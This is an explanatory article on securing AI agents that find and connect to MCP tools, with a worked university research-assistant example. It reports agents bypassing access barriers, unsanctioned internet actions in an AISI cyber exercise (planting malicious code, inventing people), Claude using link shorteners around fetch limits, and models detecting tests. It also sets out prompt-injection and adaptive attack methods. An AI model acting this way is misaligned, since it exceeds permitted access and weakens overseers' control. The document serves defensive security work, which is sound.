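A blocked route can lead an agent to look for another. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and the right response was to respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 19% for Astra. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI left out the safeguards it uses in its products. The research assistant could easily meet the same kind of barrier if the university's export tool rejects a document because it contains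 confidential material. A persistent assistant might then search for another export tool that accepts it.

The most serious example is in *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and the other two occurred in a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

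In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. The agents also used outside services that nobody had set up for them, including a file-transfer service and an anonymity network.

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. The agents used that access to contact strangers, without breaking out of their test environment. AISI's staff noticed only when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. A host that gives an agent unrestricted internet access so it can find a citation manager would take the same risk.

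Other conditions of the test limit what it shows about everyday agents. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The exercise was about breaking into systems, so it encouraged more aggressive behaviour than a literature review would. It was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the information they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and AISI can't yet say how far they understood that the people they contacted were real.

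The count of 10 runs is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left accounts and messages on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Because the runs influenced one another, a repeat of the experiment could give a very different number. The report shows that these models can behave this way under these conditions.

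Anthropic has seen milder versions outside formal tests. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But the link shorteners may be the more relevant example for an agent that finds its own tools, because Claude had a task to finish with a restricted tool and brought in an outside service that nobody had approved.

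Newer models use off-limits credentials or files less often in tests. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

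## Limiting what the agent may find, connect to and send

A rule in the host's own code still applies when a sentence hidden in a paper changes what the model asks for. MCP supplies few such rules. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that the protocol has no step in which a host decides whether it may use a server as a source of tools. An encrypted connection and OAuth don't settle that question, because a malicious server can support both. A host that admits a server also admits every tool the server lists, now or later, unless the builder adds a check such as pinning.

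Rostamzadeh and colleagues match each attack in their catalogue with the earliest layer that can stop it and a second layer in case the first fails. Builders also need a backup for each control, because every control has gaps.

### A private registry and an allowlist

If the assistant searches only a registry that the university runs, the description of CiteShelf Sync, the malicious imitation of CiteShelf, never reaches the model, however well the attacker wrote it.

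GitHub Copilot lets a company limit which MCP servers its developers can use. An administrator creates an MCP registry, for example with Microsoft's Azure API Center or a copy of the open-source registry software, and enters the registry's address in Copilot's settings. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* describes two policies. The default, "Allow all", recommends the registry's servers but lets developers use any others, so a company has to choose "Registry only" to restrict them. That policy blocks unlisted servers when someone tries to run them.

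That policy limits connections, while GitHub's settings for the agent finder limit what a search can return. A company needs both. If it restricts only the search, a developer can still add a server by hand. If it restricts only connections, the assistant can still send its search text to outside registries and read descriptions written by strangers.

Copilot checks remote servers against both the name and the address in the registry. For local servers it checks only the name. Developers can edit the configuration on their own computers, so a different program could run under an approved name. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* adds that a local server's ID must match the registry exactly, but a match doesn't verify the program's code. GitHub advises companies with strict requirements to list only remote servers.

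Enforcement also depends on which program the developer uses. When GitHub announced the feature for VS Code, Visual Studio displayed the registry but let every server run, whatever the policy. GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* describes a public preview that extends the block to the command-line agent. The policy is tied to the user's Copilot seat, so it presumably doesn't affect another company's host on the same computer. An administrator can find such gaps by trying to connect a harmless unlisted server from each program that staff use.

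Maintaining an allowlist takes staff time, and users have to wait when the tool they need isn't on it. An allowlist also can't stop injected text from causing an agent to misuse an approved server, as in the leak through GitHub's own connector.

### What an approval prompt should show

When the list has no match, the host can ask a person. For the citation manager, a useful prompt might look like this:

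```text
Connect to CiteShelf?

Publisher:   citeshelf.example (domain verified, not on the university's list)
Access:      read the library, add references; ends with this task
Will send:   60 DOIs
Already open: DraftLink (your manuscripts, read only)
Found by:    registry search, after reading a guide on guide.example
```

The user can compare the publisher's domain with the product they had in mind, and see from the scopes that the assistant can't delete anything. The third line shows what will leave the computer. The last two lines cover the combination with other connections and the possibility that a web page suggested the service, two dangers that are usually missing from a prompt about a single service. The host should fill in all of this from its own records, because an attacker may be able to influence text written by the model or the publisher.

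Many hosts offer only "Allow once" and "Always allow" for an MCP tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, give the example of a user who lets an agent email a brochure to a customer. If the user chooses "Always allow", the agent may then send any attachment to any recipient. Their program, ConLeash, offers narrower choices that limit which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. It turns the user's choice into a rule, allows later calls that fall within it, and asks again about any others. The user can also set a prohibition that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients.

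On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what the user had approved. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). Sixteen people also tried it and granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when the permissions were narrow. Narrow lasting permissions should reduce later prompts without giving the agent unlimited use of a tool. But Li, Khabra and colleagues built the 984-sequence test themselves, and they exclude malicious servers. ConLeash would not catch CiteShelf Sync keeping a copy of references that the user agreed to send, because every call stays within the rule.

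### How people respond to repeated prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a user had to approve each of our assistant's sixty references, one literature review would require more than 50 approvals.

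Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Its alternative is a classifier, a model that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful because they had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify making the classifier its default. Still, the gap is too large for these reasons to explain easily. But the classifier isn't reliable enough to work alone. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of a set of attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had designed to get past it.

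Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need more correction than commands, but people evidently read some of them. It makes sense for an agent that adds tools to ask the user one full question before connecting, and for ordinary rules to handle the sixty calls that follow.

Automatic checks can also catch connections that nobody planned. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

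### Access for one task

After approval, the host can limit what the connection allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give its holder access to a system without establishing what the holder may do there. Scopes partly solve this by limiting the permitted actions, but they often allow more than the task requires.

*ToolFence* (2026) describes a narrower permission, which the host stores at the start of a task and checks before every call. It names the tool, the effect, the permitted inputs and a budget. For our assistant, it could contain this:

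```text
tool:    add_reference
effect:  add to the user's library
inputs:  doi must come from the user's reading list
budget:  60 calls
```

An injected instruction to add a stranger's paper would fail because the paper's DOI isn't on the reading list. The check runs in ordinary code, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the instruction. But someone has to define the permission correctly, and a list that is too narrow will interrupt legitimate work.

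The host should also give up its access when the task ends by deleting the refresh token as well as the short-lived access token. The user will have to sign in again next time, but that is a minor inconvenience for a service that the agent found by itself and may never use again.

### Isolation and limits on outgoing traffic

The host can run a local server in a sandbox, where it can reach only the files it needs and a set of permitted internet addresses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs its own configuration. Each tool an agent finds therefore adds to the maintenance.

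*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested a list of permitted addresses against 91 malicious versions of a note-reading tool, all generated by a language model. Each version did its job while leaking data. The list stopped all 71 that sent the data to an attacker's own server but none of the 20 that sent it to an address on the list.

Data can leak through an allowed address because a long-running program keeps data it has received. For example, a tool for reading scanned documents might process a salary sheet and later send an invoice to an outside text-recognition service. Hidden code in the tool can attach the salary sheet to the invoice, and the request goes through because the service's address is on the list. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and addresses a tool can use, missed this attack in every trial, although it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in the same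 run.

Restarting the program for each call clears its memory, but a single call may still contain data that shouldn't all go to the same place. The researchers' own method, germline execution, makes a separate copy of the program for each group of destinations that may see the same data. Each copy receives only that data, and the host deletes the copies after the call. Hidden code still runs, but it has no other data to leak. The table shows how often planted secrets leaked in 153 attack runs. In the first four rows, each row adds a protection to the one above it.

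| Protection | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Publisher's signature checked | 74.5% |
| Labels on the tool's replies | 70.6% |
| Limits on files and addresses | 33.3% |
| New process for every call | 9.8% |
| Germline execution | 0% |

The zero is encouraging but not a guarantee, because the researchers wrote these attacks themselves and looked only for planted markers. The delay is modest, with a median task time of 2.04 seconds compared with 1.81 to 1.97 under weaker protections. The harder part is that, before the tool runs, someone has to decide which data each destination may receive.

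None of this isolates a remote service such as CiteShelf, whose code runs on its operator's machines. The host can control only what it sends to the service. For example, it can reduce a request to the sixty DOIs and refuse to attach file contents. It can also limit registry searches to a short description of the missing function, which makes it harder for injected text to leak a sentence from a manuscript through the query.

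### CaMeL, a planner that never reads the documents

The host can also keep untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, both explain how it works:

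1. A planning model receives the user's request and the available tools. It writes the whole plan as a program before the agent opens any document.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the plan needs something from a document, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model can return a value but can't call tools or change the plan.
4. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
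5. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares those records with a policy for that tool. It refuses the call if the policy doesn't allow the data to go there.

For the references, the plan could be as simple as this:

```python
for paper in read_folder("reading list"):
    doi = reader_model("Find this paper's DOI", paper)
    add_reference(doi)
```

A hidden instruction in a PDF reaches only the reader model. It can't add a line that emails a manuscript, because the interpreter runs only the lines in the plan. It can still make the reader return the DOI of a different paper, which the plan will then save. The policies in the last step are meant to stop this kind of attack. For example, a policy might accept an email address only if it came from the user, not from a document.

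Girrens and Wang tested both parts of such a design on AgentDojo with their own system, SPA, which also fixes the plan in advance. With the fixed plan alone, SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding rules on where data may flow reduced successful attacks to zero but cut completed tasks to 29.0%. About half of all runs stopped because a rule blocked a tool's output from influencing a more sensitive action. Some ordinary tasks require that influence, such as paying the amount shown on an invoice.

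The figures come from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and SPA's rules are less flexible than CaMeL's policies for individual tools, so CaMeL itself may lose less. The test also understates how useful the rules are, because AgentDojo's attacks are mostly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already blocks. The rules matter more when an attacker plants a false value, such as a bank account number.

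A fixed plan also has to include a branch for each situation the agent might meet. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average about five tool calls and four branches. Foerster and colleagues adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and their plans needed about 41 calls and 40 branches. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the protection. An attacker could also display a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch that the planner had written for real ones.

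### A tool that was unknown when the plan was written

CaMeL's planner can only use tools it has been given. If the assistant has no export tool, the plan can't include a call to one. A tool found later also has no security policy.

*ACE* (2025) describes one way to stop malicious tool descriptions from influencing an agent's plan. Its planner uses only trusted information and lists the abilities it needs, such as "turn text into a formatted document", without seeing any tool descriptions. A separate step then matches those abilities to installed tools.

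SPA has a similar mode, in which task completion fell from 53.0% to 14.1%. About 75% of runs failed because no installed tool matched the ability the planner had described. A stronger model or a looser matching rule might help, but SPA was choosing only among tools that the developer had already installed. If the matching step searched an open registry instead, it would compare the planner's request with descriptions written by strangers. ToolHijacker's descriptions could then get a malicious tool selected even if the planner never saw them.

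FIDES, a system from 2025, instead plans one step at a time and hides tool results from the planner, as Foerster and colleagues explain. It also gives the planner's context a trust label that combines the labels of everything in it. A stranger's tool definition would therefore lower the label of the whole context, and FIDES would block later calls that require trusted input. This is safe, but the assistant might find an export tool and then be unable to use it.

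ToolFence keeps the usual agent loop and reviews a missing permission once. Later calls that fit the permission go through quickly, and the developers report far less overhead than with CaMeL. Of these designs, ToolFence is the closest to a practical answer. However, it builds its permissions from the user's request and from trusted tool definitions, and a newly found tool doesn't have a trusted definition, so somebody still has to decide whether to believe the tool's own. RTBAS, which also tracks where data comes from, asks the user when its automatic checks are inconclusive, according to *PACE* (2026).

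Labels on tools could make that decision easier. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP servers declare, among other things, whether the data they return is confidential. It concludes that if agents find their own tools in an open market, companies may have to accept only trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels. A false label can defeat even a careful design. In a test reported in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, a tool returned a private email that it had kept from an earlier call. CaMeL labelled the reply as public and allowed the agent to send it to an outsider. The attack worked only because the person deploying CaMeL had declared that the tool had no side effects, which nobody can honestly do for a tool the agent has just found.

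A cautious builder can combine these ideas. When the assistant finds an export service, the host stops the plan and asks a person whether to connect. If the person agrees, the planner writes a new plan from the original request and a short tool description that the person has checked. The planner doesn't see the papers or the publisher's text. The host treats everything the tool returns as untrusted and sends the tool only the data the person approved. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a useful check. Before a CaMeL plan runs, software compares it with the policies and has the planner repair any violation. Girrens and Wang forbid such repairs because the planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. That danger is smaller if the planner has seen nothing from an attacker.

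How well this would work is unknown. According to *Kaer* (2026), existing benchmarks don't contain tasks designed to require a new plan partway through. The paper introduces 14 such tasks and 14 attacks on the replanning. In one task, an agent has to read 12 PDF invoices after the usual document reader has broken.

### The Rule of Two

A builder who can't adopt a new architecture can still limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the lethal trifecta and lists three properties:

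- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it must have a person supervising it or some other reliable check. Meta's travel assistant, for example, reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks before it books anything and can't visit web addresses it has made up.

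Property C is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it includes changes as well as messages. Our assistant reads strangers' papers and can see the user's private library. Once it can also add or delete references, it has all three properties, even if CiteShelf does what it claims and is on the university's list.

A remote tool added during a task usually returns untrusted input and sends something to an outsider with every call. The host should assume it does both, whatever the publisher declares. If the session already contains private data, adding the tool combines that data with untrusted input and a way to send it out, so the host has to ask a person or start a new session with an empty context. If the session contains only public papers, the assistant can use the tool as long as the host keeps private data out from then on.

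Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. The agent can begin with internet access and no private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A builder could therefore have the assistant look for tools first and close all outside connections before it reads any manuscripts. This works for an export program that runs locally without internet access, but not for an online service that needs the manuscript's text.

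The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on detecting an attack. Its weak point is that it lets an agent with all three properties continue if a person approves its actions. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and Anthropic's testers did so most of the time.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them with fixed or weaker attacks.

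Models have improved since then, but a later test had a similar result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only their standard safety settings, revealed every secret the testers had placed in their context.

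One defence, a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts. This supports putting limits in the host, although a filter can detect a known password much more easily than a manuscript that the model has paraphrased.

By contrast, in Anthropic's newest results, which come from an outside evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the classifier switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's comparable feature. But the testers had developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't revise them for the newer models. The result shows good protection against attacks prepared in advance, which may be most of the attacks an ordinary user meets. It doesn't show protection against attackers like those in Nasr and colleagues' study, who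 kept trying until they found something that worked.

CaMeL and the Rule of Two limit what the agent can do after an attack has fooled a model. A builder can use trained models and classifiers to make successful attacks rarer, but should rely on the host's rules to prevent anything that must never happen, such as sending an unpublished manuscript to an unknown address.

### Whether vetted lists can keep up

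A university needs to review only the tools its own staff ask for, which may amount to a few each week. Supporters of open discovery have a good argument that no team can review every new server as it appears, but most servers in a public registry will never matter to a given university.

The stronger objection is that people bypass controls that get in their way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. A researcher who has to wait a month for an export tool will probably paste the manuscript into a website instead, where the university has no control over it. A vetted list therefore needs a quick way to request additions and someone to answer the requests.

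Approved tools still need narrow access and limits on what they receive, since a review can't cover later changes to a tool or every combination of tools. But those limits can't replace the list of approved tools where private data is involved, because no sandbox or token setting can get a manuscript back once a stranger's remote service has received it.

Vetted lists of tools are the better default for an agent that handles private data. Open search is reasonable when the agent works only with public material in an isolated session, since a bad tool can then do little more than waste time or return a poor result.

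## Worked example: a research assistant that needs a citation manager and an export tool

Suppose a university wants its staff to use the research assistant. The assistant reads papers on the open web and a folder of the user's unpublished notes. A user asks it to write a literature review, save the sixty references in the citation manager Zotero, and export the review as a Word document. The assistant has no tool for saving the references or exporting the review. Zotero and the two converters below are real products, but the university, its policy, both runs and all their figures are hypothetical.

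The assistant starts with private data and untrusted content, so the university has to check every new tool for ways to send data out.

### What Zotero lets a program do

A program can reach a Zotero library through zotero.org with an API key. According to Zotero's *OAuth Key Exchange*, it can request specific permissions. For this task they would be:

```text
library_access = 1      read the personal library
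notes_access   = 0      no access to notes
write_access   = 1      change the personal library
all_groups     = none   no access to shared group libraries
```

A Zotero API key can't be limited to adding references. Write access lets a third party "make changes to your library", according to the user-facing form quoted in *Setting an API key to "100% only read mode" (including notes)*, a thread on Zotero's forum. The key also stays valid until the user revokes it.

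The requested values only pre-fill the form, and the user can still tick more boxes. In another forum thread, *MCP for Zotero*, a user got rid of an error by creating a new key with every permission switched on. The host can catch extra permissions by requesting `/keys/current`, which returns a list of what the key allows.

Zotero supports only OAuth 1.0a, an older version that doesn't fit MCP's sign-in procedure. Volunteers have written MCP servers to fill the gap. In a forum thread started to announce one of them, a member had already counted four such announcements. That server is a hosted service that stores each user's Zotero key in encrypted form, so its users have to trust the operator with their libraries. Two of the servers, *zotero-mcp* and *zotero mcp server*, have nearly the same name but are different packages on PyPI, the public index for Python software.

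Zotero 10 offers a second route that doesn't need zotero.org. Once the user switches it on, the desktop program answers requests from other programs on the same computer. Zotero requires no key for reading, so any local program can read the whole library. Before a write, it shows a dialog naming the program. "Allow" creates a key for a single write request, while "Always Allow" creates one that the program can reuse indefinitely. Either key works for every library the user can edit, including group libraries. Anyone can read a public group library, so an injected instruction could make the agent publish the user's notes by saving them there.

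The university chooses the local route and writes its own small MCP server with two tools. `find_reference` returns only titles and DOIs, and `add_references` adds items to the personal library. The server contains no code for editing or deleting items, or for using group libraries. The host copies the bibliographic details from the paper search service, so the model can't insert text from the notes into them. These limits hold only if the assistant has no command line or other way to reach Zotero directly.

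### A local and a remote converter

Zotero can export references in formats such as BibTeX and produce a formatted bibliography, but it can't turn the review into a Word document. The assistant needs a converter for that, and converters are risky to pick from search results. *FBI warns of malicious free online document converters spreading malware* (Paganini, 2025) reports that criminals use free converters to infect computers and steal information.

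Pandoc is a free converter that runs on the user's computer. The review may contain text copied from strangers' papers, so the host should treat it as untrusted even though the assistant wrote it. According to Pandoc's *A note on security*, some input formats can pull other files into the output, and a frame in an HTML page can make Pandoc fetch a local file or a web address. The `--sandbox` option blocks both, but it also keeps images out of Word documents. It doesn't restrict filters, which are add-on programs that alter a document, or the separate programs Pandoc uses to make PDFs. NVD's *CVE-2023-35936* describes an older flaw that let an attacker overwrite files during PDF conversion even with `--sandbox` on.

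The university therefore requires a current version of Pandoc, runs it in an operating-system sandbox without network access, and fixes the command:

```text
timeout 60 pandoc --sandbox --from commonmark_x --to docx \
  --output review.docx review.md +RTS -M512M -RTS
```

The time and memory limits stop Pandoc if a document would otherwise keep it running for a very long time. If the review has figures, the host can omit `--sandbox` and rely on the outer sandbox, with access only to the review's folder.

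CloudConvert is a remote service. According to CloudConvert's *MCP Server*, a connection needs three scopes: `user.read`, `task.read` and `task.write`. Only the tools that manage webhooks, which are automatic notifications to a web address, need two more scopes.

`task.write` allows more than file conversion. CloudConvert's *API Documentation* describes jobs that import a file from a web address and export the result to a public link or a storage account. An injected instruction might therefore lead the agent to create a job that sends the review to an attacker's storage. The university can't remove the `createJob` tool, because some hosts need it to upload files, so the host has to check that each job contains only an upload, a conversion and a download link.

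CloudConvert's *Security and Compliance* says that the company deletes files immediately after processing, but the download links in the MCP documentation work for 24 hours. The finished document presumably stays on the company's storage for that long unless the host deletes the job. The company also says that its staff can't access the files, but users can't check this.

Converting the review on a remote server could reveal unpublished work even without an attacker, because the assistant has read the notes and any sentence in the review may draw on them.

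| | Zotero, through the university's server | Pandoc | CloudConvert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must read | Titles and DOIs, to avoid duplicates | The review | The review |
| Must write | New references in the personal library | One Word file | A job and its output |
| Data leaves the machine | References only, if the library syncs with zotero.org | No | Yes, the whole review |

The last row can depend on a setting. Claude's *Docling MCP* (2026), an entry in the connector directory, describes a converter that can process locally or remotely. An administrator who approved it as a local tool would have to lock the setting to local.

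### The policy

| Decision | Tool or action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Found automatically | Tools in the university's registry | Strangers can't publish there, and the host sends only a fixed label such as "document converter", which can't carry private text. |
| Connected automatically | Zotero server, for `find_reference` | It runs locally and returns only titles and DOIs. |
| Connected automatically | Pandoc, with the fixed command | It has no network access and writes one file. |
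| Needs approval | `add_references` | It changes the user's library, and the references may sync to zotero.org. |
| Needs approval | CloudConvert, one file at a time | It sends the whole review to another company. |
| Refused | Any server outside the registry | Nobody at the university has examined it. |
| Refused | CloudConvert webhooks, website capture and all jobs except the permitted one | They can contact addresses the user didn't choose. |
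| Refused | Web pages other than papers returned by the search service | The model could put private text into an address. |

The host enforces every row in code. CloudConvert is on the list for formats that Pandoc handles less well, such as PDF/A, an archival format that some publishers may require. The host always uses Pandoc for Word documents.

### A run that goes well

1. The assistant finds and reads sixty papers, reads the notes and writes the review.
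2. It asks for a citation manager. The host searches the university's registry, finds the Zotero server, compares its package and tool definitions with the approved versions, and starts it.
3. The assistant calls `find_reference` and learns that four of the sixty papers are already in the library.
4. The host shows the user the other 56 titles and the name of the library. The user approves the list.
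5. The Zotero server sends the references in two batches of 28, because Zotero accepts new items as a list. Zotero shows its own dialog for each batch, and the user clicks "Allow" both times.
6. The assistant asks for a document converter. The host runs Pandoc without asking the user.
7. The host checks that all sixty DOIs are now in the library and that the Word file opens. The user looks at both before accepting the work.

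The batches in step 5 matter because Zotero accepts at most five requests for a dialog per minute. With one request per reference, the user would have to click 56 times over more than ten minutes.

The user should count the references in Zotero itself. In the *MCP for Zotero* thread, a doctoral student found that a server's counts for two collections were each off by five. The developer of another server advised against citing any count from an MCP server, including his own.

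### A run with a planted instruction

In the second run, paper 17 contains a line of white text with the claim that any review citing the paper must go through FormatHub, an invented export service. The line also includes the service's address and a request for the author's notes "for context".

Suppose the model treats this as true and sends the host a request to find FormatHub. The host sends the registry only the label "document converter", and the registry returns Pandoc and CloudConvert. The model then requests a connection to the address in the paper. The host blocks the connection because the address isn't in the registry. This stops the attack before the host contacts FormatHub, so the model never receives FormatHub's tool definitions and no data leaves the machine.

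If the model instead tries to open FormatHub's address as a web page, with a sentence from the notes in the URL, the host blocks that too. The assistant then tells the user that paper 17 appears to recommend an outside service, and exports the review with Pandoc.

A better-informed attacker would name CloudConvert, which is in the registry. The host would ask the user for approval, and a user who approved the request without reading it would send the review, and perhaps parts of the notes, to CloudConvert. The attacker still wouldn't receive any of this, because the host permits only the standard job. The policy also doesn't stop paper 17 from influencing the review, for example by getting the assistant to praise the paper's findings, so the user has to read the review critically.

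### What 300 failed attacks prove

Testers can check the rule that blocks unlisted servers like any other code, and a single connection to an unlisted server means the code has a bug. They need statistics for behavior that depends on the model, such as how often a planted line makes the assistant ask for the wrong converter.

Suppose the testers write 300 different instructions, plant each in a paper, and set up a harmless decoy converter. An attempt succeeds if the assistant asks to connect to the decoy. None of the 300 attempts succeeds.

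Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, explain how to interpret such a result. They were writing about side effects in small medical trials, but the mathematics is the same. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

```text
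(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

An assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass the test about one time in twenty by luck, so the clean result doesn't rule out a rate of nearly 1%. A quick way to estimate this upper limit is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean attempts.

A rate of 1% adds up if the assistant keeps meeting attacks. Over 100 independent exposures, the chance of at least one success is:

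```text
1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%
```

The table shows how both figures change with the size of the test.

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 exposures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

These calculations assume the attempts are independent. If the testers write only ten instructions and run each one 30 times, they also have 300 attempts, but the repeats may nearly always give the same result. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26%.

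The testers also have to notice every success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on medical harms, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a report of zero harms. The assistant's final answer may not mention a leak, so the testers could place a unique phrase in the notes and search all outgoing data for it.

### Attackers who search for a weakness

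Real attackers adapt and don't sample at random, so a bound from 300 prepared instructions doesn't apply to them.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the largest query budget.

Fixed tests can be even more misleading for a single defence. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injection, let through 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it 96% of the time with a search-based attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. In that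 study, no adaptive attack exceeded 50% against a group of strong defences that included MetaSecAlign. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends heavily on the attacker, and a better one may do more damage.

The university should run both kinds of test. The 300 prepared instructions show whether a new version of the assistant has become easier to fool. In the adaptive test, a person or another model rewrites the instruction based on the assistant's responses, and the testers record how many tries each success took. They should also assume that the model will eventually be fooled, and check that the host still refuses the connection.

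### What to log and when to review again

For each task, the host should record:

- the search label it sent and the results it received
- the documents the model had read before it asked for a tool
- every refused search, connection and call
- the version of each tool and the fingerprint of its definition
- each approval prompt as the user saw it, and the answer
- the inputs and destination of every call
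- when it created and deleted each key

The second item lets the university trace the request for FormatHub to paper 17. The log shouldn't contain the keys themselves. Zotero accepts a key in a web address but advises against it, and a host that ignored this advice would copy the key into its log with every address. The log will contain private data, such as the titles of papers behind an unpublished study, so the university should limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

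A tool should get a new review when its definition or version changes, when it requests another scope, or when there is a security notice about it. A new model in the assistant or access to another source of private data should also trigger a review, because the old one didn't cover that combination. Several refused connections to the same address suggest that someone is targeting the university.

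According to NewReleases' *github 54yyyu/zotero-mcp v0.3.0*, one Zotero project replaced links in its documentation because they led to an expired domain. Anyone can register an expired domain and offer a malicious download there without changing the project's code.

### How to withdraw access

Zotero's single-use keys expire after one write. A user who clicked "Always Allow" can press "Clear Write Authorizations" in Zotero's advanced settings, which withdraws the permission from every program at once. Local programs can still read the library until the user also turns off access for other applications.

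A user who created a key on zotero.org has to delete it there. If a program created the key, that program can send a `DELETE` request for it. Closing an account with a hosted MCP service isn't enough, because the operator may still have a copy of the key. To confirm the deletion, the user can try the old key on a private library, which should return an error.

For CloudConvert, the host should first delete the jobs, which also deletes their files, and the user should remove any webhooks. The user should then revoke the assistant's authorisation in their CloudConvert account. If the user revokes it first, the host can no longer delete the jobs, and the download links may keep working for the rest of the 24 hours. The user should also revoke any API keys they created separately, because those keys don't expire.

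Pandoc has no account or key, so the administrator only has to remove it from the registry and from the list of programs the host may start. The administrator should remove the other tools from the registry as well, or the assistant will find them again on its next task.
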